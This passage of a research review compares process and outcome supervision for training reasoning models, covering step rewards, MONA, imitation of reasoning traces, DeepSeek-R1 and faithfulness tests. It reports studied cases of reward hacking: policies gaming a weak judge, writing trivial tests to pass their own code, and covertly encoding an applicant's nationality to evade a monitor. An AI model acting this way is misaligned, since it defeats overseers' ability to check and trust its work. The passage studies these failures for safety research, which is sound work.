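- **Checked answer:** the solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the reference.

Reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on judged outcomes came next, clearly ahead of those trained by checking final answers, which rewards solutions like Tyrion's. Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear which of the two outcome methods is the fair baseline. Checking answers is more purely outcome-based, but the MATH problems may exaggerate its tendency to reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning. They consider judged outcomes more relevant and invite readers to draw their own conclusions. Judged outcomes are also the better stand-in for RRM, where a person examining a solution with help could reject it for a wrong step. Step labels still did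 better than judged outcomes, so knowing where the mistake was helped.

The controlled version varied only the labels, so it isolates the value of process feedback for training a reward model. It does not test imitating expert reasoning, because no policy was trained to copy anyone's steps. Lightman and colleagues did not train a policy on the rewards either, and they graded the selected solutions only by their final answers. They argue that supervising steps is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, but they measured only accuracy. They claim a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method they consider safer was also more accurate.

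When there is no reference answer, a person can reject a solution only by finding a mistake in it. Marking the first mistake therefore takes little more work than judging the whole solution, and the labeller can ignore everything after it. This makes step labels more attractive for the tasks RRM is meant for. On problems with an answer key, outcome labels are cheaper because a program can produce them for almost nothing.

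### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues found similar accuracy with process and outcome feedback, while Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process feedback. Lightman and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the amount of feedback. In their controlled experiment, a small number of solutions with step labels did about as well as a large number with outcome labels, which resembles the situation in the earlier paper. Step labels did better when the number of solutions was equal. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems. Most attempts at these contain an error somewhere, so marking a solution wrong gives the reward model little information.

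The main results also come from different comparisons. Uesato and colleagues compared a policy that imitated solutions with one that learned from right answers, whereas Lightman and colleagues compared two reward models choosing among solutions by the same policy. Uesato and colleagues also compared two reward models applied to the imitating policy. Training the reward model on steps rather than final answers reduced wrong answers from 14.8% to 14.1%, or by about nine problems out of 1,319. This difference is in the same direction as Lightman and colleagues' result, but is too small to mean much.

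Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because their scores describe models from 2022 and 2023, before the success of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning models made reinforcement learning a leading way to train reasoning. Later work has moved from selecting solutions with reward models to training the policy directly with rewards. Results have been mixed, and DeepSeek reported that step rewards had not worked well for it.

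### Programs that check the steps

People are slow to label steps, and a learned reward model can score them wrongly. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by having a program check claims in the reasoning trace, a method they call verifiable process supervision. Their main test was chess, where the policy had to analyse a position and then name the best move.

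The policy first learned a fixed format by supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 artificial analyses. Each analysis considered three moves and stated, among other things, whether the move captured a piece, how play might continue and how likely the player was to win. The researchers generated these analyses from the output of Stockfish, a strong chess program. During reinforcement learning, simple rules extracted each claim from the policy's own analyses, and a program compared it with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's evaluation. The total reward was

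R = R<sub>format</sub> + R<sub>accuracy</sub> + λ · (w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>r<sub>K</sub>)

where r<sub>k</sub> is the score for one type of claim, w<sub>k</sub> is its weight and λ balances reasoning against the choice of move. The weights shifted during training towards whatever the policy was worst at. The policy soon learned to recognise checks, for example, so the weight for that claim fell to its minimum within 20 training steps.

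The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The last column shows how often the policy chose the move with the highest chance of winning according to its own analysis.

| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated chance of winning | Choice agrees with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying analyses | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Copying, then reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
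| Copying, then reward for the move and the claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding the claims as well as the move greatly improved the quality of the reasoning and left accuracy about the same. Rewarding the move alone raised accuracy but damaged the analysis. The damage was worse in a second model, whose chosen move agreed with its analysis only 31.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues counted a missing estimate of the chance of winning as an error of 100 points, so omissions may account for part of the increase in error on those estimates.

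The top row shows that a policy can copy the form of an analysis, and stay consistent with it, while usually missing the best move. It is not a fair test of how well a policy trained by imitation can play chess, because the examples were few and meant mainly to teach the format.

A smaller test on school mathematics gave a similar result. Rewarding the steps as well as the answers barely changed accuracy, which was 76.3% compared with 76.0% for answers alone, but it raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 65.8% to 90.5%. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that outcome-only training degrades step-level arithmetic, but in their results the share of correct steps rose slightly, from 63.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 65.8% after outcome-only training. Agreement between the trace and the final answer fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

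They also tried replacing the program with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated each chess analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. These ratings became part of the reward. Two other language models then judged the results on a five-point scale. GPT-4o gave the policy trained on ratings an average of 2.2 and the policy trained on checked claims 3.4, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 2.6 and 3.5. A policy trained only to choose good moves scored 2.7 with both judges, higher than the policy trained on ratings. Kim and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on ratings had started writing informally, as if thinking out loud, and suspect that GPT-4o-mini mistook this style for careful reasoning. They don't report this policy's accuracy, so the comparison covers only the quality of reasoning.

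This looks like reward hacking of a weak judge, which is also a danger for RRM. But GPT-4o-mini had not been trained as an evaluator, and it rated general qualities instead of looking for false claims. DeepSeek's trained verifier was a much stronger version of the same idea.

Checking claims by program added only about 20 seconds to a training step of 610 seconds, while the language-model judge added about 25% to training time. However, the program relies on Stockfish, which already evaluates each position better than the policy does. Few of the tasks people want AI to help with have such a reference. Kim and colleagues mention two related projects from 2026, one that checks steps in tasks with a structure given in advance and one that passes formal versions of the steps to a theorem prover. Both also need steps that a program can verify.

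### Better answers with worse reasoning

Rewarding a model's reasoning steps does not always improve them. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a small model (half a billion parameters) on school mathematics and varied only the reward. One version rewarded the proportion of steps whose calculations matched those in a written solution, and penalised the model for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the solution had. Another rewarded only the final answer, and three more mixed the two rewards.

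| Reward | Right final answers | Traces judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

Rewarding only steps gave the highest accuracy but the worst reasoning. The policy wrote long solutions that repeated steps, contradicted themselves and digressed before returning to the right calculation. Palandye and colleagues' measurements show that its traces were less valid and further in length from the written solutions, although they state in their abstract that step rewards had the opposite effect. Adding a small reward for the final answer seems to have corrected the problem, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Increasing the weight on the final answer to 90% did not help, as accuracy was just 49.3%, lower than for the policy that received no step reward.

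These results are tentative because Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The measure of validity and GPT-4o's analysis of errors also covered only 45 questions each. The failure is easy to understand, though, because a reward for matching calculations is a proxy for good reasoning, and a policy can match many calculations in a solution that makes no sense as a whole. This kind of reward also makes copying and rewarding harder to distinguish, since the policy earns reward by reproducing the intermediate results of a written solution.

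### Rewarding foresight

Step rewards leave another route to reward hacking open. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it, even if every step also receives its own score. A policy can therefore learn an innocent-looking early step that makes later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed this incentive. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the difference lies in what each action a<sub>i</sub> is trained to maximise:

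- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** r<sub>i</sub> + γr<sub>i+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>i+2</sub> + …
- **MONA:** r<sub>i</sub> + A<sub>i</sub>

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A<sub>i</sub> is the approval of an overseer who predicts how useful the action will be. Training is short-sighted, so planning has to come from the overseer's foresight. The overseer can use a reward model, a prediction market or an entire research project to decide, but must not look at what happens after the action.

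In one test, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rewarded the test cases for being valid and correct, but not for covering the difficult cases. Suppose thorough and easy tests both earn 1.0, and the code then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning sees totals of 1.6 and 2.0 and reinforces the easy tests. MONA sees 1.0 either way at the first step, so it has no reason to prefer them. (The figures are illustrative.)

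The experiment followed this pattern in ten runs of each method. The ordinary policy learned to write trivial tests and earned more reward, but its code did badly on high-quality tests the policy had never seen. The MONA policy earned less reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same reward scheme, and MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to notice it. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for improvement. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

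A second test bears more directly on interpretability. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary policy used nationality without mentioning it, by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When they changed only the nationality, the ordinary policy's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA policy's stayed at about the best level possible without using nationality. A readable summary and a step-level penalty therefore did not stop the model from covertly using nationality when later rewards could influence the summary.

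The hacking returned when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its score as the approval. The policy again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time as a signal to the fixed copy. An RRM evaluator could provide the approval MONA needs by judging a proposal before anyone acts on it, but not by waiting to see how the proposal turns out.

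MONA does not protect against a single action that earns undeserved reward on its own. In the programming test, the policy could still write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected output. It also still has an incentive to make a bad plan sound convincing to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement, and limiting each step to what the overseer can evaluate accurately.

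The loss in performance is harder to measure. MONA earns less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, but in the programming and loan tests it lost only reward that it should not have had. In a third test, a policy pushed blocks into a hole on a simple grid. Random errors in the overseer's foresight made the short-sighted policy less reliable, but letting it look somewhat further ahead restored good performance without hacking. Farquhar and colleagues expect the larger loss to be brilliant strategies that no overseer would approve in advance, like AlphaGo's move 37. In January 2025 they thought the dangers were too limited to justify giving up such strategies, and they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time.

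The MONA paper also says that MONA can reach higher performance than imitation learning. This is plausible, because an overseer may recognise a good step that no expert would have thought to demonstrate. The paper's experiments cannot confirm it, because they compare two ways of learning from the same rewards and include no policy trained to copy an expert.

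## Experiments that copied reasoning traces or learned from results

The imitating policies in the step-reward experiments copied short written solutions or analyses that a program had generated. Imitating expert reasoning also requires the expert to write down steps that normally stay unspoken. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia and several universities tried this with people who had competed in mathematics.

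### Fifty problems worked by people

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked volunteers to solve 50 competition problems and explain their thinking in great detail. One problem was to find all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The volunteers then revised the whole set three times:

1. The first version recorded their thought process at much greater length than a textbook would.
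2. The second added labelled phases, including "But wait..." where an approach ran into trouble.
3. The third worked through simple special cases before the general problem.
4. The fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them.

Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on each version. They also fine-tuned it on traces written for the same 50 problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model already trained to reason at length. They tested the models on 256 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions, with 64 attempts at each problem.

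| Training examples | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| 20 traces by the reasoning model | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| 50 traces by the reasoning model | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| None (a 72-billion-parameter maths model that does not reason at length) | 11.7% | 16.1% |

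The model learned very little from the human solutions. The same base model reached 5.4% without any fine-tuning when its prompt contained 20 of the reasoning model's traces. With 256 test problems, the standard error of a majority-vote score near 15% is about two percentage points, so the differences between the human versions may be mostly chance, but the gap between human and model traces is far too large to be explained that way.

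Du and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Length was not the cause, because model traces that were shorter on average than any of the human versions still produced 19.7%. Fifty model traces with wrong final answers did as well as correct ones, at 21.2%. Removing phrases such as "but wait" from the model traces also made little difference.

One explanation they suggest is that several people wrote the human solutions, each in a different style, which makes it hard to learn a pattern from 50 examples. When a language model edited the fourth version, single-attempt accuracy rose to between 7.8% and 10.0%, perhaps because the editing made the style more uniform.

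They also observed that people usually write up their reasoning after solving the problem, so they tend to state the conclusion first and justify it afterwards. For example, a person might start by saying that a triangle is equilateral, whereas a model might conclude this only after finding that angles A and B are equal, and then that B and C are equal. The fourth version corrected the order, but the volunteers were still rearranging finished solutions and could not restore false starts that nobody had recorded. This is a serious difficulty for imitating expert reasoning, because the unspoken steps may be the ones experts find hardest to remember.

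The experiment is the most direct test of the 2018 idea, but it is small. It tested whether a few dozen examples could bring out an ability the base model already had, not whether thousands could teach a new one. The result also depends on the student, since models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained little or nothing even from the reasoning model's traces. QwQ and the student belong to the same family of models, which probably made QwQ's traces easier to learn. Du and colleagues scored only final answers, so they could not say whether the reasoning of the model trained on human solutions was easier to follow.

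A fairer test would use many more problems and a few experts who write in a similar style. It would record them as they work, including their dead ends. The model traces would come from an unrelated model family, and both sources of data would get the same budget. The test would also check whether the steps were sound and whether readers understood them. Du and colleagues plan to make the human solutions more consistent and remain optimistic that carefully prepared human reasoning could work.

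### What a student takes from a trace

Training a model on wrong reasoning traces can work almost as well as training it on correct ones, because much of what the model learns is how to organise its work. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged 4,618 of QwQ's maths traces in different ways and fine-tuned an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B on each damaged set.

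| Training traces | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All exploratory steps deleted, leaving the finished solution | 49.5% |

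The student learned nearly as much from traces in which half the digits were random as from the originals, although a person could not have checked the calculations in them. It could already do arithmetic, and it learned from the traces when to check a result or try another approach. Shuffling the steps destroyed that information. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), shuffling two-thirds of the steps cut accuracy by 13.3 points compared with unaltered traces, and shuffling all of them cut it by 16.7. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to four and five problems, and the averages are more reliable evidence of the same pattern.

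The bottom row may help explain Du and colleagues' result. Each of QwQ's traces contained exploratory thinking followed by a clean, step-by-step solution. When Li and colleagues kept only the clean solution, the student became less accurate than it had been before training. People's written-up solutions may fail because they also leave out the exploratory thinking.

The student could also copy the appearance of careful reasoning without its benefits. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted, it wrote nine times as much text as the original model and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, but its average accuracy was only 53.5%. A reader who took those words as signs of checking would have trusted the model too much.

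Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shape of Thought* that student models learn best from text close to what they would have written themselves. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on human solutions and on traces from a 27-billion-parameter model. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 17% accuracy when trained on human solutions to the MATH problems, 19% when trained on model traces with wrong answers, and 23% when trained on model traces with right answers.

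To separate wording from content, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. On a test of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 20% in the small student (about 15 problems) and from 30% to 37% in the one with 9 billion parameters (about 35 problems). In the 9-billion-parameter student, the paraphrases beat every other kind of training data. This is encouraging for imitating experts because it suggests that a developer can keep an expert's steps and change only the wording, though someone would still have to check that the paraphrase kept the steps intact.

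Familiar wording did not make up for bad content. Chandra and colleagues also generated traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas. By the student's initial training loss, these were as close to its own writing as good model traces. Accuracy was 18% when they were a quarter of the training data, about the same as with human solutions, and fell to 8% when they were all of it. The earlier traces with wrong answers had helped because many contained only a slip in otherwise sound work.

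### Learning to reason from right answers

Reinforcement learning on final answers avoids the problem of finding good traces to copy, because the policy produces its own. DeepSeek first described its two best-known models of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it released in January of that year. The revised account appeared in *Nature* in September as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. (This is not the Guo who wrote *The Deterministic Horizon*.)

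The simpler model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Its prompt template required it to write its reasoning before its answer, and a program checked the answer. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, a correct solution earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. The model received a separate reward for format.

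The learning algorithm compares several answers to the same question. If the i-th answer in a group earns reward r<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers and four are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely, including any unsound steps they contain. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

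During training, the average accuracy of a single attempt on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. (The January version gave 71.0% for a single attempt.) The policy also began to write much longer traces, in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. One intermediate version wrote "an aha moment" in the middle of a calculation, and the policy's use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions after peer review.

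In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek writes that the base model from which R1-Zero developed these habits had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and written reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add such material on purpose. So although the policy received no demonstrations during reinforcement learning, it had already imitated human and machine reasoning on a very large scale.

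### Making the reasoning readable

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. This would be expected from the 2018 comparison, because the reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the steps. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base, alternating between training it to copy examples and training it with rewards.

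Training began with a few thousand example traces in a conversational style. Some came from R1-Zero's output, which annotators had edited for readability, so the model was partly copying reasoning that R1-Zero had learned through reinforcement learning. The table covers the later stages.

| Model | Training added at this stage | AIME 2024 | Graduate science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
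| R1-Zero | Reward for right answers | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | Copying the readable traces | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | Copying selected model outputs and general text | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general preferences | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

Copying the readable traces produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples. Later training restored the AIME score, but the final model remained below R1-Zero on the science questions and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 78.8% against R1-Zero's 88.1%. Some of this loss may come from the later stages also teaching the model to write and converse, rather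 than from making its reasoning readable.

DeepSeek also rewarded language consistency, measured as the proportion of words in the trace that were in the intended language. In a separate comparison, this reward kept the language stable but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result. The reward is a simple kind of process feedback because it depends on the trace, but it measures only which language the model uses. A trace entirely in English can still contain unsound reasoning. Human readers have since rated R1's traces poorly for interpretability.

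DeepSeek tried rewarding the soundness of each reasoning step, but this did not work. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was right, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labels were too slow to collect. When it used a learned model to score steps, the policy exploited that model's errors, and retraining the scoring model took more resources. Steps are even harder to judge in long traces. According to the supplement, a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote at first, so an unfinished response is a poor guide to the eventual result. A strict step-level judge would penalise a failed attempt even if it led the model to the solution.

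Despite the failure, models may still be able to judge written reasoning usefully. DeepSeek's later proof-writing system relied on a trained verifier, though this verifier scored finished proofs and could take a correction into account.

In the supplement, DeepSeek also makes a case for copying, arguing that supervised fine-tuning "enhances interpretability" because what the model learns is tied to observable examples. This is true in a limited sense, as developers can read the examples and see what they asked the model to imitate. But the examples don't show how the model reaches a particular answer, and DeepSeek did not test whether fine-tuned models were easier to understand.

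### Copying a reasoning model

After training R1, DeepSeek distilled it into smaller models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces. As an alternative to distillation, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The directly trained model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6%.

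Other developers needed much less data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 17,000 of R1's traces and raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. They also got similar results by adjusting fewer than 5% of the model's parameters.

In these results, imitation was the stronger method, at least for small models, contrary to the usual expectation. A small model exploring alone rarely finds the long, self-correcting solutions that a large one discovers, so it receives little useful reward. Imitation trains it directly on those solutions. But this requires a teacher, and DeepSeek produced its teacher by applying reinforcement learning to a much larger model. Distillation can therefore transfer a capability with little compute, but its success doesn't show that imitation could have created that capability.

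### New abilities or better odds

In April 2025, a dispute began over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained with rewards for right answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models often solved more problems when k reached the hundreds.

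An invented example shows how both can be true. A base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>), while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training had concentrated the policy on solutions the base model could already find and had narrowed its range. They found that distillation differed because a stronger teacher's traces could introduce reasoning that the student lacked. DeepSeek gives a fairly similar account in its supplement, saying that pre-training enabled the base model to generate plausible solutions and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

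Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would get a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model scored higher than its base model on AIME problems at every k they tested. Another language model judged the reasoning, so this result depends on how accurately it did so. Yue and colleagues had inspected some traces by hand and found valid solutions among the base models' answers to hard problems, so lucky guesses do not account for all of those models' correct answers.

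Liu, Diao and colleagues gave a different reply in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range of problems the model could solve shrank after training.

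The studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Short training on mathematics, which base models have already seen a lot of, mostly makes them more likely to produce solutions they were already capable of producing. Longer training on less familiar tasks can lead to new solutions. Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the largest ones, so it does not settle what the biggest training runs achieve.

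The dispute matters less for economic competitiveness than for theory. Even if outcome training only made each attempt more likely to be correct, it would still be very valuable, because a customer who asks for a proof or a program wants the first attempt to work. Choosing the one good answer among 256 requires a reliable evaluator, and for most tasks nobody has one. The dispute is more relevant to the 2018 comparison, because outcome training may depend more on previously imitated reasoning than the contrast between copying and rewarding implies.

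### Inferring a reward from expert reasoning

Expert traces can also be used to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well, then trains a policy on that reward. Because the policy learns from its own attempts, it should be better able to recover from situations the expert never demonstrated, where the errors of pure imitation compound.

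Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call their version R-AIRL. A critic learns to tell good traces from bad ones. The good set contains the expert's traces and any policy traces that reach the same answer. The bad set contains policy traces that reach a different answer, and expert traces into which the researchers have inserted errors. If the critic assigns a piece of text the probability D of belonging to the good set, the reward is

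v = log D − log(1 − D)

A probability of 0.9 therefore gives a score of about 2.2, and a probability of 0.1 gives about −2.2. The researchers tried scoring every token, one in every 15, or only the last. As the policy improves, the critic trains on the policy's new attempts.

R-AIRL did better than fine-tuning on the same traces in seven of nine comparisons, which covered three models and three sets of questions. The clearest gains were in school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with fine-tuning. But on a set of broad academic questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 43.3% with R-AIRL and 47.2% with fine-tuning.

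The headline count slightly overstates the method's success because it takes the best of three R-AIRL variants in each case. The main comparison also leaves out the models' accuracy before training, so part of the gap could be due to fine-tuning making capable models worse. The expert's traces contain final answers, and the critic learns to favour policy traces that match them. On school mathematics, this comes close to checking against an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues stress that they use no outside verifier. The variant that scored only the last token was the best in seven of the nine cases, which also suggests that much of the benefit came from the answers rather than the expert's steps.

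The critic is more interesting as an inspection tool, because its score tends to fall sharply at the first mistake and a developer can look for that fall. In a test on arithmetic traces with one inserted error, the largest fall came within one token of the error in up to 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The best reported figure, 86.1%, allows a margin of seven tokens, for which chance would give 56%. The critic had trained on deliberately damaged traces, so it may be worse at finding errors that arise naturally.

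R-AIRL gives up one safety advantage of imitation because its policy can exploit an evaluator. This problem showed up when every token was scored. The reward could rise without accuracy improving, and one policy ended at 38.4% accuracy on school mathematics.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried to make the inferred reward easy to inspect. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. The reward combines these features, their squares and their pairwise products, so a developer has only 44 weights to examine. With a language model as judge, a small model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Adding PARED raised this to 85.8%.

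The experiment concerned the quality and tone of answers to adults and children, not reasoning traces, but it supports the argument that a separate reward can be easier to understand than a policy. However, Wiliński and colleagues found a shortcut involving response length, and caution that a small set of readable features does not prevent a policy from over-optimising the reward.

### Steps that a program can run

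*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a program to convert people's written solutions to school maths problems into sequences of labelled actions: read, plan, call a calculator, observe the result, verify and answer. The policy learned to reproduce these sequences, but a real calculator supplied the result whenever the policy called one.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, proper use of the calculator, an orderly process and, with the lowest priority, resemblance to the converted human solution. The reward for resemblance applied only when the attempt was correct or had used the calculator well. Otherwise the policy could have earned reward for copying the form of a solution while getting the calculation wrong.

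Tests on a model with 7 billion parameters show what each ingredient added.

| Training | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| Copying the written solutions | 78.1% |
| Copying the executable version | 79.1% |
| Copying the executable version, then reward for the answer only | 82.4% |
| Copying the executable version, then all the rewards | 86.0% |

Copying made little difference to accuracy, since training on the written solutions solved only about nine more problems out of 1,319. It mainly affected form. The proportion of traces that followed the required structure rose from 41.2% to 68.7% when the policy copied the executable version, and to 82.4% after all the rewards. Removing the reward for resembling the human solution lowered the score by 1.8 points, so people's steps were still slightly useful at the end.

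Executable steps improve one part of interpretability, because a reader can confirm that a calculation took place. In ordinary text, a model can write down a sum and then use a different number, whereas with executable steps the calculator's result enters the trace before the model continues. The reader still has to decide whether it was the right calculation. Dixit and colleagues warn that a well-structured trace can contain a wrong plan or misuse a correct result. Their method suits tasks in which a program can carry out the important steps, which is true of few of the tasks that motivated recursive reward modelling.

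### Whose reasoning the model copies

Much of this research uses "expert" differently from Leike and colleagues, who in 2018 based their argument for trust on a human expert whose reasoning people believe to be aligned with the user. In the most successful copying experiments, the expert was a language model such as QwQ or R1. People wrote only one of the three sets of demonstrations in the R-AIRL experiments, the set for school mathematics. Language models wrote the medical set, and doctors checked its quality.

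The argument for trust does not automatically extend to such teachers, because a student can inherit their faults. Developers usually keep only the traces that end in a right answer, which lets bad reasoning through. Chandra and colleagues examined ten traces with right answers from their 27-billion-parameter teacher and found fundamental flaws in four. One problem was to count the ways a student could choose four courses out of six if English and at least one of two mathematics courses were compulsory. The teacher counted some combinations twice and left others out, and the errors cancelled to give the right answer, nine.

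Faults outside mathematics can also get past a check on the final number, which does not test how the teacher responds to a dangerous request. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate, roughly comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and warns that some prompts can get around its safeguards. A developer who distils R1 therefore needs separate evidence about the student's behaviour.

Copying a reasoning model also weakens the argument that imitation avoids the dangers of training with rewards. The student never receives a reward, but its teacher learned from rewards and may have picked up habits that earned them for the wrong reasons. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce any such habits in the traces.

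## Tests of whether written reasoning shows how the model decided

Process feedback can correct a model's reasoning only if the supervisor sees the steps that led to the result. For example, a doctor might correct a faulty step in a model's written diagnosis when the model picked that diagnosis because it came first in a list. The correction may teach the model to write a better step without changing how it chooses. Whether the written steps show how the model decided matters less when the steps themselves are what the user wants, as with a proof, which a mathematician can check without knowing how the model found it.

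Nobody has a full record of a language model's actual reasoning to compare with its trace. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the trace or the question and observing how this affects the answer.

### Altering a step and planting a hint

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model writes that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, then answers yes. A tester could change 1996 to 2006 in this reasoning and ask for the answer again. If the model now answers no, the written date affects its answer. If it still answers yes, it may have got the answer from somewhere else, such as facts it memorised in training. The tester can also cut the reasoning off after the first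 date and see whether the model already answers yes.

An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have noticed the wrong date and corrected for it. A changed answer shows that the trace affects the answer, but the trace may still leave out other influences.

Hint tests check whether the trace leaves out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding that the user thinks the answer is A, and the model switches to A. They then check whether the trace mentions the user's suggestion. Only questions where the hint changed the answer count. Hypothetically, if hints change 40 answers and 10 of those traces mention the hint, the mention rate is 25%.

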